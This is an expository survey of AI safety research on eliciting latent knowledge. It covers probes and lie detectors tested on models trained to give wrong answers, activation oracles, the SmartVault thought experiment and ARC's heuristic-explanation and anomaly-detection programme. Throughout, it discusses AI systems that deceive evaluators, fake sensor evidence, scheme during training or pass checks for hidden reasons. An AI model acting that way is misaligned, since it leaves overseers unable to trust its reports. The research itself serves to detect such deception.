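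Current methods are far from producing a general log of what a model believes. A standard probe tests for one claim that researchers chose in advance. Chalmers reports some progress by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to determine which name goes with which country. Together, the probes could recover claims such as "Greg lives in Italy". They can find combinations that nobody listed beforehand, but only of the kinds of concept they were trained on.

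### Models trained to give wrong answers

To test whether a probe reads what a model knows or what it is about to output, researchers need models in which the two differ. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 tasks. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 31 = 53.

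Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen true answer above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The best method, which used labels and paired answers, recovered 89 per cent of the gap between the untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored 0.79, recovering 75 per cent of the gap between a probe that followed Bob (0.53) and one trained on Alice's hard questions (0.87).

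The models seem to compute the right answer in Bob's prompts even when they don't need it to produce his wrong one. In one task, Bob decides whether one sentence contradicts another just by looking for words such as "not", and the best method still recovered 86 per cent of the gap on the hard questions. The addition result is less clear, because Bob's answer there depends on the true sum, and the models may compute the sum only for that reason.

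Probes on middle layers tended to give the true answer, while probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's. CCS recovered 54 per cent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15 per cent when trained on all the questions, although its supposed advantage was that it could learn from unlabelled questions. Mallen and colleagues also tried flagging unusual activations instead of reading off the answer, and the best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

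Later tests have been less encouraging. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to say the opposite of what they believed, and used their written reasoning to check that they held the hidden belief. Smith and colleagues argue that training a model to deceive does not by itself establish what it believes, so a check like this is necessary. Across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, activation-based detectors were more accurate on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. On the 13 trained models, their accuracy fell sharply. A language model that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs appeared in their reasoning.

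Role-play also remains a problem for probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to identify the false answers reliably, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. Farquhar and colleagues had predicted something similar from their experiments with Alice.

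Even a perfect detector of falsehood would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false, as Mary did when she told John that Valentino had been ill. A probe that sorts every claim into true or false also has no category for claims the model has not settled. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) uses a probe with more than two categories. A probe would need a third category to classify "the key is 83" for the agent that stops after 20 divisions.

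### Asking another model to interpret the activations

A newer approach replaces the probe with a language model that answers questions about activations in ordinary English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted activations from a target model into the early layers of a fine-tuned copy of it, then asked the copy questions such as "Is this statement true?" They trained the copy on about a million examples, in which it had to answer questions about the target's instructions, give a yes-or-no classification, or predict the words before or after the activations.

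The resulting oracles could find information that was not in the target's prompt. In one test, the target had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. An oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the target's internals. In another test, the oracle identified a hidden instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. But oracles often guess, because their training did not teach them to express uncertainty.

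An oracle can also sometimes reconstruct the target's text from the activations and work out the answer itself. Suppose the target has read that the key is the smaller prime factor of 8051, but has not factored the number. An oracle that recovers this sentence and factors 8051 could report that the key is 83. The answer would be correct but would present an implicit belief of the target as explicit. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) set aside such differences in logical skill by assuming that every agent makes the best possible use of its model of the world. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that text reconstruction makes oracles hard to evaluate, and proposes using better training conversations and activations from several layers at once.

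Leaving the answer out of the text is one way to control for reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the favourite foods, sports and other details of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a name. The oracles for three open models named the right detail about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent without training. The figure for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35 per cent.

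The low scores may partly reflect how the target models stored the facts. The models correctly answered over 80 per cent of open questions, such as "What is Maria's favourite food?", but did little better than chance when Karvonen and colleagues turned the same facts into yes-or-no questions. An oracle that reported only "the model believes that Maria's favourite food is pizza" would omit which kinds of question the model can answer using that belief.

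## Eliciting latent knowledge: what the model is asked to report

Probes and activation oracles extract a model's beliefs from its activations. Developers could instead train the model to report its beliefs when asked, even on matters they cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this training problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). They mainly worry that training may produce a system that gives whatever answer a human judge would accept. Developers also have to decide what the system should report when its information determines an answer it has not worked out.

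### The diamond and the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues imagine the SmartVault, a security system that guards a diamond with many sensors and mechanical devices. Its owners cannot follow the complicated plans needed to stop a skilled thief, so an AI chooses the plans. The AI uses a predictor, which takes a camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People rate predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video they would rate highly.

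If a plan swaps the diamond for a fake, the resulting video can look just as good as one in which the diamond is safe. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor would almost certainly have to represent the swap somewhere in its computation. Developers could add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can train the reporter only on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and must hope that it also answers honestly in other scenes.

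To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each model the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

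One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It finds the diamond's position and reports the value of the human's variable that covers it. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video, and reports what a person would conclude from them. The two give the same answers wherever a person would be right, which includes every training scene if the labels are correct. If the diamond is gone but the AI fakes the video well enough, the direct translator answers that it is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the labellers make even one mistake, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake.

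Christiano and colleagues list signs that would together make it clear that a system knew its answer was wrong, but they do not define knowledge. One sign is that some feature of the system's computation tracks the fact in question and so reduces the system's errors. This sign is closer to explicit than to implicit belief. A predictor that had read the definition of the key but had not factored 8051 could not use the key to forecast what number a successful user will type.

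### Where limited inference enters

One way to separate the two reporters is to take labels from someone who knows more than an observer. A person operates the SmartVault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels the scene. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The observer had the concepts and evidence to find flaw 9 but didn't think of it. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this scene wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

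A better human simulator would also get it right. It could draw as many conclusions as possible from the human's model of the world, check all 100 flaws and find number 9. It would still fail if the AI exploited a fact about transistors that the human's model leaves out. "What a person would believe" can therefore mean what the person actually concludes or what follows from the person's model. The operator's labels rule out a reporter that simulates the person's actual conclusions, but not one that comes close to simulating what follows from the model.

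No reporter could draw every conclusion. Christiano and colleagues point out that an operator could encrypt a text that an observer identical to the operator would need exponentially long to recover. For simplicity, they imagine a predictor that lists every possible world and calculates the probability of each. Such a predictor would be logically omniscient, but they expect a real one to use approximations. They also considered other kinds of reasoner, including one that makes deductions in propositional logic, and found that none changed the problem qualitatively.

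Penalising reporters for computation might also favour honesty. Suppose the predictor has already found the prime factors of a 300-digit number and used them in its forecast. The direct translator can look them up, while a human simulator that had only the number would have to factor it. But the penalty helps only if training includes such cases. Neither reporter could read an encrypted text that the predictor has not deciphered, so that case would not separate them. If the predictor's network has 10¹³ variables, translating them may also take more computation than simulating a person, and the penalty could then favour the human simulator.

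Preferring reporters that use less computation can even favour a dishonest one. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the robber has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is still undecided. A dishonest reporter can answer "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is, so it finishes sooner than an honest one.

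### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl and colleagues restate the problem with causal influence diagrams, the kind of causal model that Ward and colleagues used to define intention. An arrow into the agent's decision means the agent observes the variable it comes from. All other variables are latent for the agent, though it may be able to infer them. Some variables are also latent for the developers, whose feedback cannot depend directly on them.

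The framework uses two diagrams, one for the environment as it is and one for the environment as the agent takes it to be. Suppose someone asks about a variable Y, and the agent has observed o. The answer y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible answer ŷ,

where Pr_A gives the agent's own probabilities. An honest answer is thus the agent's best guess. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time will occasionally be honest and wrong. So will a referee who wrongly thinks that the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules their accurate calls.

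The definition sets no minimum level of confidence. If the agent at the keypad has narrowed the key to 73, 79, 83 and 89 and gives each a probability of 1/4, it can honestly assert any of the four. It cannot reply that it doesn't know, because the only answers in the model are values of the variable. Friedl and colleagues note that the definition would have to change if people wanted probabilities instead of a best guess.

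Honesty and truthfulness coincide for some agents. An agent is *robustly capable* if it follows the best possible policy however the distribution of the variables changes. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent's observations settle the answer, and the agent is close enough to robustly capable, its best guesses are always true. The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that such an agent must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment. That theorem covers almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility, provided that no single policy is best under every distribution and that the decision affects the agent's utility only directly. For these agents, developers who could always tell whether an answer was true could reward honesty by rewarding true answers.

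### When training produces an evaluation simulator

In practice, a human or automatic evaluator rewards the agent when its answer matches the evaluator's own. Friedl and colleagues use the term *evaluation simulator* for an agent that reports what the evaluator would think is true. This generalises the human simulator to include automatic evaluators.

One of their theorems is that, under the same conditions as the earlier result, every robustly capable agent will be an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the answer the evaluator is most likely to give differs from the answer most likely to be true. Suppose an engineer who labels programs overlooks 80 per cent of bugs of a certain kind, and the agent recognises such a bug. Calling the program correct earns the reward 80 per cent of the time, and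 calling it faulty only 20 per cent. Random mistakes do not have this effect. If the engineer mislabelled 5 per cent of all programs at random, honest answers would still earn the most reward.

The other theorem applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, as long as it would make some outside training. It assumes that the training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of matching the evaluator. The two goals lead to the same answers throughout training but to different answers where the evaluator is wrong. An agent that pursues the second goal makes no mistakes in training, so the method may produce it.

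This establishes a risk, but not how large it is. A probe is a very simple reporter, and the best probes that Mallen and colleagues trained on easy questions mostly followed the truth on hard ones. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that choose between agents by examining their internal computation. The penalties on complexity and computation are such methods, but Christiano and colleagues found a possible counterexample to each one they considered.

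### A bug in plain sight

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the second theorem with an agent that predicts whether programs are correct. A human engineer labels the training programs accurately, but later programs contain bugs too subtle for the engineer to detect. The agent may have learned to report either whether a program is correct or only what the engineer would say.

In this example, whether the program meets its specification depends only on the text of the two, which the agent can see. The same program and specification give the same answer in every possible world, so an agent with coherent probabilities gives the true answer probability 1, and no other answer would be honest. If it called a faulty program correct, it would count as dishonest, just as an AI that miscalculates the key counts as lying in van Ditmarsch's logic.

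Friedl and colleagues do not state that conclusion. Inferring it from their definitions also takes a premise that the definitions don't require, that the agent's probabilities respect what the program text logically fixes. Without this premise, an agent's diagram could give a probability of 0.9 to a particular faulty program being correct. Calling the program correct would then be honest, even though most of the agent's probability would be on an impossible world. Friedl and colleagues' assumption that agents make optimal use of their models does not exclude this, because the error is in the model itself. The premise isn't needed for robustly capable agents, because the program text settles the answer and their best guesses are true. But no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it meets its specification on all inputs.

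The same difficulty applies to the engineer. In the formula for feedback, the evaluator's best guess comes from the true model of the environment, so an engineer who could see the whole program would never miss a bug, however subtle. The theorems avoid this because their proofs treat the evaluator's verdict as a separate variable, which can differ from the truth for any reason. But "learnable" then has an odd meaning, because the engineer's mistakes count as learnable even if they follow from the program text by a rule that no feasible computation could discover.

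The second theorem would probably still hold if honesty meant reporting what a limited agent had actually concluded. Its proof needs only two goals that agree throughout training and diverge later, and a more realistic notion of honesty would not rule out such goals. The first theorem is less likely to hold, because a limited agent might fail to work out which mistakes the evaluator will make.

### Stored, derivable or entailed

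Before training a reporter, developers must decide which of an agent's beliefs it should report. Suppose the agent at the keypad has accepted the definition of the key, divided 8051 by the first 20 primes and stopped. Someone then asks what the key is.

| What the reporter should report | Correct report | What the reporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| What the system has stored | 73, 79, 83 or 89, not yet determined | Access to the system's internal state, and a way to answer without calculating anything new |
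| What the system can derive within a budget | 83 or 89 after two more divisions, 83 after three | The system's own procedure, a starting state and a stated budget |
| What the system's information entails | 83 | The system's information and any correct method, however long it takes |

A reporter that reports what the system has stored must be able to answer that the system hasn't settled a question. It must also not work out answers that the system hasn't, as an activation oracle might. Researchers could test for this by giving the system numbers that it had no time to factor. If the reporter supplied the factors anyway, it would be reporting its own calculation.

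To find out what the system can derive, the reporter could run it longer. The result depends on how much computation is allowed and on the wording of the question. "Is the key 83?" takes one division to answer, because the question supplies the number to try, while "What is the key?" takes three. If the system made a mistake in its extra divisions and arrived at 89, an honest report of what it derived would be 89.

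A reporter that states what the system's information entails hardly needs the system, because an ordinary factoring program can do the job once it has the definition. But such a reporter might never answer for a number with 300 digits. If the system's information is wrong, the reporter's answers may also be wrong.

Christiano and colleagues require the modified system to run about as fast as the original, so it cannot report everything its information entails. In their diamond example, it only needs to report what is stored, because the predictor has already used the tampering to forecast the video. For other purposes, reporting stored information is not enough. An AI that wrote a program and never checked it could honestly report that it had found no bugs, but its users would probably want to know what a minute of checking would reveal.

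### Reinterpreting the network

Even if training were guaranteed to produce a translator, a reporter that answers only by matching words to features of the predictor's network, its answers might not be honest. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns something to each of its terms. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, and logicians can often construct one out of numbers or other objects. Similarly, training may find an interpretation of the network that makes the human teachers' answers true, regardless of what the network's features originally represented.

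In an example network with two on-off units, unit a is on when the diamond is in the room, and unit b is on when the camera shows a diamond. A reporter has to match "the diamond is in the room" to one of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of the two units. If the camera works in every training scene, four of these functions fit all the labels.

| Situation | a | b | a and b | a or b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
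| Diamond present, camera working | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Diamond gone, camera working | no | no | no | no |
| Diamond gone, camera showing a fake | no | yes | no | yes |
| Diamond present, camera broken | yes | no | no | yes |

With 20 units there are over a million possible states, and each state missing from the training data doubles the number of functions that fit the data. More data and a preference for simple functions would eliminate many of these. But a reporter could learn a general procedure that works out what the teacher would say and then constructs an interpretation that makes that answer true. This reporter would give the same answers as the human simulator, even though it would formally be a translator.

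Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that altering a network and checking whether its output changes in the right way is not enough to exclude false interpretations. Researchers often treat a network as carrying out an algorithm if they can map its activations to the algorithm's variables so that changing one has the same effect as changing the other. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues found maps that passed every such test on language models whose parameters were still random and which could not do the task.

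Allowing only linear maps avoids this result, but some evidence suggests that networks do not store all their information linearly. The maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as Sutter and colleagues' models were trained, so a simple map is better evidence than a complicated one. This is little help in the cases that worry Christiano and colleagues most, where the correct translation is itself very complicated and a reporter can easily "make up" the structure that researchers are looking for.

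One proposed remedy is to train the reporter on the judgments of experts in mechanistic interpretability, who work out what the parts of a network do. They would start with small parts and move on to larger ones, interpreting the network during training and tracking each concept from its first appearance. The idea of tracking concepts comes from the philosophy of language. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers learned the name from earlier ones. A concept's history might likewise show what it represents when its present role in the network does not.

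This would favor a reporter that respects the network's structure. But interpretability researchers cannot yet explain whole networks, and the reporter would copy any systematic mistakes they made. These researchers would also be the new evaluators, so the second theorem would apply again, and training might produce a simulator of them. According to *ELK Thought Dump*, philosophers call an imaginary being a "radical interpreter" if it has all the information needed to work out what a language means but does not yet understand it. Unlike such a being, the developers of a reporter cannot consult the facts about the diamond.

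### When the concepts do not match

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables. The vault with the keypad meets this condition because everyone involved has the concept of a prime factor. An ontology mismatch arises when an AI's model of the world lacks the concepts people use in their questions.

Christiano and colleagues describe people who believe that bad air, or miasma, causes influenza, and an AI that models viruses. If a virus makes ten guests ill after a party, the AI should probably answer that there was miasma, since the word refers to whatever normally causes such outbreaks. If someone poisoned the guests, it should not, even though people might still infer miasma from the symptoms. Christiano and colleagues consider such cases too unclear to count decisively against a training method, and concentrate on questions with unambiguous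 answers.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), an early formal treatment, considers an agent that replaces its model of the world and has to carry its goals over to the new one. If U assigns a value to each state of the old model, and φ maps states of the new model to states of the old one, then U(φ(s)) gives the value of a new state s. In general, φ yields a probability distribution over old states instead of a single state. The paper proposes choosing φ by comparing the structure of the two models, ignoring labels, so that they make similar predictions about what the agent will observe. Christiano and colleagues object that this method could again produce the human simulator. If a faked camera feed looks exactly like the feed of a safe diamond, mapping the faked state to "the diamond is safe" reproduces the expected observations perfectly.

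The question of how much inference to count as belief also arises here. A system that tracks every atom in a room has enough information to settle whether a diamond is there, but it may never have calculated the answer. The direct translator is supposed to calculate it by applying a function to the system's variables. If any function is allowed, the translator could use one that takes the stored number 8051 and returns its smaller prime factor. It would then report 83 whether or not the system had done any factoring, and everything entailed by the system's information would count as something it "knows". Limiting the computation allowed for translation prevents this, but a strict limit might also exclude an honest translation from atoms to diamonds.

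Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study when translation is possible. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe but may explain them with different hidden variables. They give conditions that guarantee that one agent's hidden variables are a function of the other's, and prove that without further constraints no more general conditions can guarantee this. If the conditions hold only approximately, the conclusion still holds approximately. This does not by itself provide a reporter, because the function may be hard to find or slow to compute. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* instead looks for a heuristic explanation of why the predictor's computation produces its usual pattern of predictions.

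## Estimating what a network computes without a proof

A network's weights determine its output on every input. If the network would help a thief on one input in a billion, that is a mathematical fact about the weights, and in Hintikka's model anyone who knows the weights already believes it. Actual developers would need to test about a billion random inputs to catch the behaviour once, and a proof that it never happens may be too long to write down or too hard to find. The Alignment Research Center therefore looks for reasoned estimates, which are based on an analysis of the network and can be revised when people notice something new. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is partly a problem of logical uncertainty, because developers can be unsure of facts that follow from the weights they already have.

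The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into three tasks: making this kind of argument precise, finding such arguments for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular output occurs for the reason given in the argument.

### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a rule that mathematicians often use informally. If we have estimates of Pr(A) and Pr(B) but know nothing about how A and B are related, we estimate

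Pr(A and B) ≈ Pr(A) × Pr(B),

and revise this if we later notice a connection.

A small circuit modelled on one of their examples has three inputs, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Gate g outputs 1 if a and c differ and at least one of a and b is 1. Gate h outputs 1 if a and c differ and at least one of b and c is 1. The circuit outputs 1 if exactly one gate does. Inputs a and c differ half the time, and at least one of any two inputs is 1 three quarters of the time, so we first estimate that each gate outputs 1 with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.

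| What we have noticed | Estimated probability that the circuit outputs 1 |
|---|---|
| No connection between g and h | 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47 |
| Both gates need a and c to differ | 1/2 × (3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4) = 3/16, or about 0.19 |
| When a and c differ, the gates disagree only if b is 0 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |

The last estimate is exact, because the circuit outputs 1 on two of the eight possible combinations of inputs. With 300 inputs, nobody could check every combination, but a person could still work through the gates in order and correct for any connections they noticed between the gates' values.

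Such estimates can be wrong by chance. By the rule of thumb that a number near N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime, we expect about one pair of primes x and x + 2 between 10,000 and 10,100. Known connections between x and x + 2 raise the general estimate for such pairs by about 30 per cent, mainly because x + 2 is odd whenever x is. There are four pairs in that range.

An overlooked connection can cause a larger error. Similar reasoning gives probability 1 to the claim that some two positive cubes add up to another cube, but no such cubes exist. The estimate treats possible solutions as unrelated, even though a formula turns any solution into infinitely many larger ones, and analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Once a search finds no small solutions, the probability falls from 1 to 0. The original estimate accounted for chance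 but not for the possibility that someone would find such a formula.

### What a heuristic estimator should do

A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and outputs an estimate of Y's value, written G(Y | Π). Like a proof checker, it does not search for arguments itself, but it gives a best guess even when the arguments do not determine that value.

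*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. Before any digit is computed, each is assumed to average 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and proofs for all 20 digits bring it to the true value, 78. The first proof moved the estimate away from the true value, which even an ideal estimator could not always avoid.

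The 2022 paper asks for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y (linearity).
- For any proof that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives (respect for proofs).
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
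- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

An estimator of this kind can be hyperintensional. It must estimate 2 as 2, but it need not estimate 2 × 2 as 4 until it has an argument that they are equal. At the vault, an estimator whose only arguments are the 20 failed divisions might estimate the smaller prime factor of 8051 as 81, the average of 73, 79, 83 and 89. Once it has a proof that the factor is 83, linearity and respect for proofs together require it to estimate 83.

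Christiano and colleagues' 2024 paper adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One version of this, iterated estimation, requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever Π′ is part of Π. Before seeing any proofs about the digits, for example, the estimator should expect its estimate after the first proof to be 90. If it expected 92, it should already have raised its estimate. A related property, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's errors about one quantity be unpredictable from its estimates of others.

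However, a program could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising expressions that contain its own code and returning its current estimate, which would not make its other estimates any more reasonable. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried requiring zero average error over a range of similar problems. One test case was the permanent of a square table of numbers, which one finds by multiplying one entry from each row and column and adding up the results for every way of choosing them. They combined three simple estimates of the permanent by linear regression, which met the requirement but sometimes gave a negative estimate for tables with no negative entries, whose permanent can't be negative. A more natural combination avoided this but failed the requirement. They concluded that the requirement was not an adequate substitute.

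Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives an algorithm for circuits that satisfies two of the six properties, linearity and respect for proofs. But uninformative arguments change its estimates, so it lacks a third. In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator with all six, and the 2024 paper still describes finding a reasonable one as an open problem.

A logical inductor, by contrast, learns which methods to rely on from their past success. As Christiano and colleagues point out, it would not raise its probability for "there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 2" just because someone showed it the argument from independence, though it might eventually do so after similar arguments had led to accurate predictions. A heuristic estimator should respond to the argument immediately. This suits an agent that has only one attempt at the vault, a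 case that logical induction's long-run guarantees do not cover. But a heuristic estimator is not guaranteed to approach the truth over time, and someone could skew its estimate by computing only the positive terms of a long sum.

### Flagging an output produced for an unusual reason

In the diamond example, developers want to know when a reassuring video does not mean that the diamond is safe. The Alignment Research Center proposes starting with cases where nobody has tampered with the camera. Developers look for arguments Π that explain why the predictor's videos in these cases show the diamond. When a new plan also produces a reassuring video, they use the estimator to estimate how likely that video was from Π alone. If the diamond is there and the camera works, the usual explanation still applies and the estimate is high. If the plan puts a fake image in front of the camera, the usual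 explanation should fail and the estimate should be low, in which case the developers flag the plan.

The 2024 paper states this for any network in terms of its loss, which measures how badly the network does on an input. Suppose Π explains why the average loss in training is low, and the loss on a new input x is also low. If G(loss on x | Π) is high, the network is doing well on x for some other reason. For example, a financial assistant might do well in training by making good investments, and later do well by laundering money in a way the loss function does not detect.

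This method would not need a reporter that translates the network's concepts into human ones, and nobody would have to understand Π. But it detects unusual reasons whether or not they are bad, so a plan that protects the diamond in a completely new way might also trigger the alarm. And if Π is so general that it covers any method of producing a good video, it will also cover a faked one.

Researchers have so far tested simpler detectors, which look for cases that differ from normal ones. Johnston et al. (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many of these on the kind of "quirky" models that Mallen and colleagues introduced. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one of its researchers, reports that nobody has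 turned the full proposal into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold.

### Whether there is always an explanation to find

The method fails if a network can behave well for no reason that anyone could write down. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which always give different outputs for different inputs.

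Take a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and if the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing such an output. The probability that none does is therefore about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, the chance is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones.

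According to the conjecture, some polynomial-time program can check explanations for this property. Every circuit that has the property has an explanation of at most polynomial length that the program accepts, and 99 per cent of random circuits have no such explanation. Replacing 99 with 100 per cent would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which is probably false. The weaker version lets the program accept some circuits that lack the property, so an accepted explanation is evidence that a circuit has the property but doesn't prove it.

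An earlier version used circuits that output 1 on every input. It failed to capture the idea because a program could test for this by trying some inputs, without any explanation, and because many random circuits have constant outputs. The current version has modest support. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the circuits with the property had a very obvious structure that explained it. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose testing the idea on random neural networks instead. They prove that wide networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when their activation function, the rule each unit applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs.

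Some coincidences are due to chance and need no further explanation. Hilton notes that 10 bits can specify roughly 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1 per cent chance of having some property, about 10 should have it. Only a much larger number would need explaining. The centre has said that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

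### Estimates for networks with random weights

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a more practical standard, the matching sampling principle. For any network design, there should be an estimator that, given a short explanation of the particular network, is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term the centre has not formally defined. Roughly, it may not assume that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. If a network outputs 1 on 100 random inputs, a sampler estimates an average output of 1. A mechanistic estimator with a default estimate of 0 would adjust only for those 100 outputs until it had an explanation that covered the rest.

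Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the sampling needed. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Detecting it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about three million.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The weights were random and the inputs normally distributed. The algorithm estimates the averages of each layer's activations, the correlations between them and, in its more detailed versions, how far they depart from a normal distribution. It calculates each layer's statistics from those of the layer before, without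 running any inputs through the network.

The networks had 4 to 256 units per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. At a width of 256, the best versions of the algorithm had a mean squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling did in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling, though the theory predicts that they would again do better in a wider network. Without two adjustments that the theory had suggested, the algorithm's error no longer fell as networks became wider.

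The results for rare events bear most directly on safety. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the algorithm estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 per cent. Sampling with the same amount of computation would do worse than guessing zero.

A network of this width with four hidden layers has about 330,000 weights, far fewer than a current language model, and it was untrained. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random weights. They also used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. In 2025 the centre had also reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer. Trained networks are the ones that matter for ELK, and their weights contain structure that an estimator could use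 only with an explanation.

### Objections to the programme

Even if every network has an explanation, finding it may be infeasible, which the centre has long regarded as the main technical risk. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its outputs. If someone had scrambled a network's weights in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. The centre proposes to watch training instead and record each structure as it forms, which it expects to take about as much computation as the training itself.

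*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a difficulty about scheming, in which a model behaves well in training to serve a hidden goal. The search for an explanation favours whatever accounts for the model's good performance, so it could leave out the hidden goal, which may contribute nothing to that performance. The explanation must include scheming without also covering the many other details that do not affect performance, and the critic did not see how it could. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied that ARC had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025, though the critic might not find them more comforting.

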